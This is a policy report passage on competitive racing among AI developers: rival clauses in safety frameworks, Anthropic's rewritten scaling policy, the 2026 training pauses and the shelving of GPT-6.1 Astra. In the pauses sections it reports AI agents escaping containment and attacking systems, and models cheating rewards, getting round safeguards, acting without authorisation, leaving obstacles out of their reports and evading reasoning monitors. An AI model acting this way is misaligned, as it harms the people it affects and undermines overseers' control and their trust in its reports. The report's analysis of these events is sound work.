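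| Company | Version | How a rival's model can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Google may lower the recommended security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
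| Amazon | February 2025 | Amazon considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its safety framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September but kept the argument that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

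Meta's rule could have the largest effect with the least publicity. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same dangerous help, Meta can conclude that its own model is not essential to the harm and therefore not critical. The stricter requirements would then never apply, so Meta would not have to lower a safeguard or announce anything. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Google and Meta have both weakened or dropped pledges to pause since these versions of their policies, so the wording on rivals may have changed too.

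### How comparisons with rivals can go wrong

The reasoning behind these clauses is plausible. If anyone can already use a dangerous model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model may achieve little. But this justifies weaker safeguards only if the rival's model is as capable, its safeguards are weaker, and a second poorly protected model would add little harm. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of this.

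Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Rivals' safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some confidential and others do not show in a model's behaviour.

How much harm a second model adds depends on the type of danger. A second model could help a terrorist who doesn't know which model has the weakest safeguards, finds that model difficult to use, or may learn more by combining the two. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, so a second careless product means more victims. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, where adding a second such model roughly doubles the danger. Williams and colleagues also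 point out that the argument would sound odd in aviation, where no regulator would let a company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Accurate comparisons could also erode standards. One careless developer might lead all the others to lower their safeguards at once, or standards might slip through many small decisions. In a hypothetical case where companies make ten decisions in a row and each raises the total risk by 5 percent, the total ends up 63 percent higher.

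OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its rival partly guards against a downward spiral. If two developers follow that rule and judge each other correctly, the decline soon stops, because once one has lowered its safeguards to just above the other's, the rule doesn't allow the other to go lower. But if each underestimates the other's safeguards, both can keep lowering their own while each believes it is the more careful one. Williams and colleagues expect errors in that direction, since companies may overrate their own safety measures and competition may reinforce the bias.

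OpenAI's clause allows it to respond only to a rival's carelessness, whereas players who copied their rivals in Han and colleagues' simulations also responded to care. The clause does not seem intended as a deterrent either, since OpenAI's stated reason is only that a rival's poorly protected model would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, a firm keeps to a safe speed partly because it knows its rival will start racing again if it doesn't.

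### Anthropic's condition about its lead

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

From its first version in 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any other developer that was about to cross one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It promised that if it lowered its own safeguards in response, it would also press the American government to regulate. Williams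 and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

Many people nevertheless believed that the pledge to pause was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026, admitted in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this impression had been easy to get and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

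The rewritten policy no longer contains the general pledge. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets out what the company will do in three situations involving competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The last row of this table describes a situation for which Anthropic makes no specific promise in the appendix.

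| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it would delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
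| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind | Nothing specific | It "would strongly consider pausing" |

The condition about a significant lead closely resembles a prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public information, in which the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. In that model, the leader gives up safety gradually as its lead shrinks, whereas Anthropic's promise ends at a cutoff that the policy does not define. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, so neither had a clear lead. On that evidence, the promise would not have applied then, even if the models had been highly capable.

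Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing rule, because restraint by some firms leads to restraint by others. Both promises depend on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to plan for strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. It now plans for weaker safeguards and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This change matters when nobody can find out what rivals are doing, because the new policy then leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas the old one would have kept the strong ones.

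In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it considers appropriate, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). This does not commit it to pausing, and every company has the same freedom.

### The case for and against restraint by one company

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint achieves little unless the others join in. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

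Anthropic's policy has separate columns for what the company plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, it recommends security strong enough to stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects but does not promise to reach that standard. To the extent that competition explains this gap, it is racing as defined here, because the company would take more care if its rivals had to do the same. Competition may not explain the whole gap, since some security measures may be too difficult for any company at present and others may achieve little unless every developer adopts them.

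In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that no company's framework gave the fear of falling behind as a reason for weaker safeguards. Four months later, Anthropic gave a version of that reason, which is better evidence of motive than the earlier frameworks offer. Anthropic presented falling behind as a loss for safety rather than for its business, but the two are hard to separate because the company needs revenue to do its research, and an argument that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier also suits its investors.

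Race models give the defence only partial support. In Gan's model, restraint by one firm helps, but much less than a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution. If they are right, a company that makes its caution conditional may lose some of this influence.

Williams and Freund make a similar criticism. They argue that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. They worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

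Even so, they came to view the rewrite more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires regular reports on overall risk, including the risk from some models used only inside the company, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

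The policy shows how Anthropic expects to respond to careless rivals. It is not a documented case of the company taking less care, because Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard when it made the change.

### Emails and resignations

Private messages can reveal motives that published policies omit. Emails from OpenAI's early years became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that if humanity could not be stopped from developing AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI was meant to prevent a dictatorship based on AGI, and acknowledged Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one.

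These emails are rare direct evidence of enmity. They suggest that OpenAI's founders considered Google's success considerably worse than their own, at least partly because they distrusted what Google would do with the power. But Altman was trying to win Musk's support and may have stressed a threat he knew Musk feared. The emails also come from a legal dispute in which each side chose what to present. They help explain why OpenAI joined the race, but they do not concern any particular precaution.

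Employees who resign are better placed to describe how a company treats safety. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The newsletter Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

The missing computing power is a concrete reduction in safety effort. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" is weaker evidence that competition caused it, since a company without rivals would also want to sell attractive products. He joined Anthropic later that month, so he had some reason to favour a competitor, although he had already given up a senior position.

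Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI and resigned that October, came closer to naming competition as the cause. He warned that a "zero-sum mentality increases the likelihood of corner-cutting on safety". But he was arguing for cooperation with China, and his warning was general.

Staff may not know enough to say more. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what promises the company had made or whether it had kept them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous".

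Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a post on 8 September, quoted in Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts received more than 100 million views.

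Coxon left before his stock options vested. With Anthropic preparing to go public, this may have cost him a great deal of money, so it is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right about the danger. He knew how both companies built their models, but the passage Kim quotes does not identify a safeguard that either company weakened because of the other.

### Two chief executives at Davos

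At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." He added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*.

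Taken at face value, both men were describing racing in the sense used here. Amodei said the lack of an agreement with rivals was making his company move faster than he thought best for the world. Executives seldom admit this about their own products. The admission fits the policy Anthropic published a month later and the essay on slowing development Amodei wrote in September.

The answers committed neither man to anything unless every competitor agreed. A pause could also benefit their companies by keeping them near the top and sparing them the cost of the next generation of models. Both men may still have been sincere. Bueno de Mesquita makes the same point about executives who call for regulation.

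The exchange does not establish that Fudenberg and Koh's model is right, because competitors in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everyone pause rather than everyone race. But each of them would keep racing if the others stopped. Hassabis and Amodei said what they would advocate before a pause, which is not the same as what their companies would do if a rival had already paused and they could take its customers.

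### A survey of 272 experts

People outside the companies have less to gain from blaming competitors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 that asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously in several rounds and can change their answers after reading each other's reasons.

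One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states rush to build and deploy AI for an advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities. They put the chance that it would lead to catastrophic harm at 16.6 percent, with a margin of error from 12.0 to 21.6 percent. If society took pragmatic precautions, they expected the chance to be between 5 and 10 percent.

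"Catastrophic" here includes outcomes as different as more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses. Google's parent company lost about that much market value after one mistake in a demonstration of Bard. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence it. The core research team declared no competing interests, though some panel members may have worked for organisations with a stake in AI. The panel was also not fully independent of race theory, since it included Stephen Cave, who wrote an early paper on the dangers of an AI race. Many of the study's co-authors served on the panel, and the co-authors include The Anh Han, whose race model is described earlier in this report. A few people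 among 272 would hardly change the averages, but experts who know the race models may expect what the models predict.

The survey also cannot test whether competition makes developers less careful, because its definition of the risk already assumes it does. The experts judged how much harm would follow. Few of them could have known what happened inside a company as a rival's launch approached.

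## Pauses, delays and withheld models

At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei discussed what they would do if every competitor agreed to pause. Later in 2026, several developers stopped or withheld something without such an agreement. Simple race models do not predict this, because a company that holds back alone loses ground.

A company that pauses can still be racing. It might stop for two weeks and yet move faster over the year than it would if a rule slowed everyone. Judging a pause requires knowing what stopped and for how long, what continued, and what rivals did in the meantime.

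### Two early cases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published a replica of the full-size model. OpenAI sold no products at the time, so it lost little by waiting.

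Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay looks much like a leader's wait under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing rule, but the releases that followed did not look like joint pacing. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as Claude, and Google opened Bard to the public a week later despite two reviewers' objections.

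### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, Anthropic privately warned senior American officials that a model it had not yet released made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 7 April, Anthropic announced that the model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public, and another column in the Axios series listed that decision among the most important facts about AI that spring.

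Anthropic gave up the mass market for this model but not all the revenue from it, because selected organisations could still pay to use a preview version. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the price as $125 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes). The most expensive models on general sale in November cost $40 per million.

Rivals kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring, and Google and Alibaba both released models on 19 May. Some of Anthropic's competitors later restricted access at first too, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in the summer. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic's caution, but the American government had asked for time to assess GPT-5.6, so OpenAI may have been responding to officials instead.

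### The training pauses

According to Axios, Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated attacks by their agents, but that both were reportedly working on more powerful models meanwhile.

Most of what they paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) describes it as one of the techniques behind the rapid recent progress. Its particular danger is that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting round safeguards.

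OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused this kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic said it aimed to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to PBS.

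OpenAI began a broader pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It halted reinforcement learning and also stopped using its most capable models internally. It then had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October.

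| Case | What stopped | For how long | What the company launched | What rivals launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models due for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | Grok 4.6 (12 August), Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and external hacking tests | Several weeks | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Astra |
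| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | For good, though a successor came out on 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2, on sale by 25 November |

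In the first three cases, the company restricted the riskiest part of development but continued its commercial work, launching a new model during the pause or within days of it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while its training pause was still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

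OpenAI was under heavy competitive pressure. It tied with Anthropic for first place on Artificial Analysis's index in early September, but Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by the end of the month. A simple race model would predict that a developer that has just lost the lead will rush out its next model. OpenAI did the opposite, which makes this the clearest case of restraint by a developer under pressure.

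The cancellation set OpenAI back only modestly, however. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before and promised more models soon. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks after the cancellation. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI claims that Astra beats Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

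It is uncertain how much the delay improved safety. OpenAI had criticised how well GPT-6.1 stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the successor's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than the shelved GPT-6.1.

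### Whether rivals responded

No rival visibly slowed down because OpenAI or Anthropic had paused. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August (9to5Mac). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began (Reuters), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended (9to5Google).

There is also no sign that rivals sped up to exploit the pauses. OpenAI disclosed its September pause by the 25th, so Anthropic had probably settled on its launch date without knowing about it. Google had only a few days between the disclosure and its own announcement, and companies plan launches further ahead than that. An 11-day pause is also too short for a competitor to train a new model in response. The dates therefore don't show whether rivals ignored the pause or had no time to react.

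Even a willing rival would have found it hard to match OpenAI's pause. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that had stopped training in solidarity and waited for the announcement to resume would have lost three weeks to OpenAI. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* treats late news of a stop as an obstacle to restraint, whereas in this case the news that came late was of a restart.

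The August pauses fit the pacing rule in one respect, because the companies that paused were at the top of the rankings while xAI, further behind, kept going. But OpenAI and Anthropic resumed when they were satisfied with their own security, without waiting for anyone to catch up. The September pattern was closer to the reverse of the rule, since Anthropic advanced while OpenAI, level or slightly behind, stood still.

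Meta's conduct does not fit the pacing rule either. Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta was well behind the leaders in June, and the rule gives a follower no reason to wait. Zuckerberg cited the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a common slowdown, so he had an interest in showing that companies can restrain themselves.

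OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The rule captures this condition, because in the race model a firm that has gone beyond the safety threshold also waits for safety to catch up. But OpenAI was waiting mainly for better containment of its agents, which is only one part of what the threshold represents.

### Other reasons to hold back

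A company may hold back a model for reasons that have little to do with concern for the public, the simplest being that the model isn't good enough. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports what it has done, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about sales. In such a case, a precaution does little harm to a company's position in the race because it also improves the product.

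Legal risk probably mattered too. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and any of them could in principle seek damages. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called AI developers' potential civil and criminal liability "incredible". If fear of lawsuits caused some of the restraint, the pauses support Askell and colleagues' argument that liability can keep competitors from neglecting safety.

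Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. This gave them a reason to pause, because another breach just before the sale could have frightened investors. But Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also face pressure to keep improving their products to justify their valuations, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. OpenAI, which had postponed its own listing to 2027, released GPT-6.2 Astra only days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing is consistent with an attempt to draw attention away from Anthropic, but no evidence shows that this was the motive.

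Government pressure could explain some of the timing in September, since OpenAI confirmed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump. It explains slower development less well, because Trump had just written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow the industry down.

A shortage of computing power might explain part of the restriction on Mythos Preview. The high price suggests that the model was expensive to run, and a company without enough chips to serve everyone has to limit access. No public evidence shows that Anthropic restricted the model for this reason, and the company's warnings to officials are direct evidence for the security explanation.

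The order of events favours the companies' own account of the training pauses. OpenAI lost control of its agents, stopped, repaired its systems and started again. Lawsuits, investors and officials gave it further reasons to take the problem seriously, but the loss of control is still needed to explain the pause. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a visible accident can make a developer stop despite competition, but much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for a danger that has not yet caused an accident.

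### Calls for a common limit

While these companies were pausing on their own, people who worked at them argued that unilateral pauses were not enough. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition by AI employees, urged the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Fortune later counted more than 1,300 signatories.

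The petition was more than a staff protest against management, since Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. He also said that he had discussed the need for slower development with White House officials. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how, by September, executives and researchers were appealing to governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes.

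On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of almost 4,000 words. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, summarises its three proposals:

1. AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments should try to bring authoritarian governments into a global effort.

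Anthropic unilaterally committed to only the first of these. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026).

Altman and Musk endorsed the essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argues that the leading companies should go further and stop using their computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered to do this.

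Fudenberg and Koh expect inside evaluators to help rivals keep track of each other's pace, but evaluators have so far reported on safety weaknesses instead. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described weaknesses inside OpenAI from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Such a review can make a developer safer, but rivals cannot learn from it how fast the developer is moving.

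Only Amodei's second proposal would change the incentive to hurry, and it requires all the main competitors to take part. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic favours legally enforceable ways for competing companies to coordinate. Any company could break a voluntary agreement when a rival gets ahead.

### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in each company. The companies promised to "self-police". The accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development, and Gan calculates that audits of this kind do not slow a race by themselves.

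Development continued much as before. OpenAI restarted training two days later, then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. OpenAI classes Astra as its first released model with "High" capability for AI self-improvement. Anthropic went public, and it had released Claude Fable 5.2 by 25 November. Proposals for binding rules circulated in Congress, including a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year.

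The most specific proposal for a common limit came from a company, OpenAI. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested in its *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they have met a concrete safety milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

Pachocki would base the limit partly on log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. For each token in a test text, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The measure is the average of these values with the logarithm's sign reversed:

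log-perplexity = average of −log p

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, or typical probabilities of 37 and 40 percent for the correct token. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

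A shared limit of this kind would work much like the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. It would also require developers to reveal how capable their unreleased models are. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position.

Scores on this measure are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token. Suppose the −log p values for a passage add up to 12. A model that splits the passage into 15 tokens scores 0.80, and one that splits it into 20 scores 0.60, although both predict the passage equally well. Scoring per character instead would remove this distortion, but it would not correct for companies training on different mixtures of data, a problem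 Pachocki himself raises.

Another objection is that log-perplexity does not register improvements made after the first stage of training, including much of the progress in reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, because developers are getting more out of the same chips. Those gains would also be a problem for limits on computing power, such as Gan's rule, which limits the share that firms devote to capability research.

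OpenAI's AI speed limit is so far only a proposal. In *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept it. OpenAI has not promised to stop at the limit if other developers do not.

Pachocki's figures show a steep acceleration in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. OpenAI was therefore able to stop part of its training twice in two months and still have one of its fastest years in another part. The pauses may still have had an effect, because OpenAI mainly paused reinforcement learning, and log-perplexity tracks the earlier stage of training.

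### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described a dispute over whether to keep such models for internal use only or stop training new ones. Some thought the problems of controlling these models could be solved, while others wanted training to stop altogether. Several employees of frontier developers thought executives did not grasp the danger.

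The number of sources makes this stronger evidence than a single resignation. But the sources are anonymous, and they describe fears and arguments rather than a decision to withhold a particular model. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company has announced a general halt. The day before Mills's report, OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT.

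A company can still use a model that it withholds from the public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Parekh estimates that one research run at Anthropic used 31 million output tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what the most generous consumer subscription would allow. OpenAI reports that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models. A developer that withholds its best model therefore loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one. If it sells products made with the model, as some people in the industry suggest, it may not lose much revenue.

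Withholding a model makes the public less exposed to its misuse, but it could still escape the company's control. Unreleased models took part in the summer's attacks, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Rivals would also know less about each other's progress, which in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* makes a safe pace harder to sustain. A developer that wanted to slow the race would have to slow training, as Anthropic says it did with a recent model, or limit how it uses its models in its own research.

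## Rivalry between the United States and China

A binding limit on the speed of AI development would need government support, and the two governments whose companies lead the field treat each other as rivals. People who say the United States and China are racing make up to three claims: that both governments want the same prize, that each takes less care because of the other, and that the rivalry makes regulation impossible. The third claim comes mostly from companies that would be regulated, so it needs to be checked separately.

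### Whether both governments want the same prize

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, declares a race for "global dominance" in AI. It describes the prize as the world's largest AI ecosystem, which would set international standards and bring economic and military benefits. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project with a narrower goal, to be first to AGI. That goal is closer to the single victory in Armstrong and colleagues' model than a large market share is, since a country can gain market share gradually and lose it again.

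China's plans focus mainly on industry. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China can meet these adoption targets with good, cheap models, even if a foreign company has a better one.

Specialists disagree about whether China's leaders also want artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the kind that already existed. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2022 that Chinese scientists were pursuing general AI seriously and by several routes. DeepSeek's founder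 has named AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described superintelligence as the ultimate aim.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

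The sceptics have the better evidence about the Chinese state, since a founder's goals are not government policy. Beijing also lets DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their best models for anyone to download, which fits poorly with pursuing a decisive military advantage. But publishing can also help a country that is behind attract foreign customers and developers, so the policy could change if Chinese models took the lead.

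### Chip controls and DeepSeek R1

The most forceful American measures restrict China's access to chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had given the rationale a month earlier, saying that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

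Export controls slow the rival without requiring the country that imposes them to move faster or test less, so they are not racing in the sense used here. Most race models leave this option out because they treat each competitor's capability as given.

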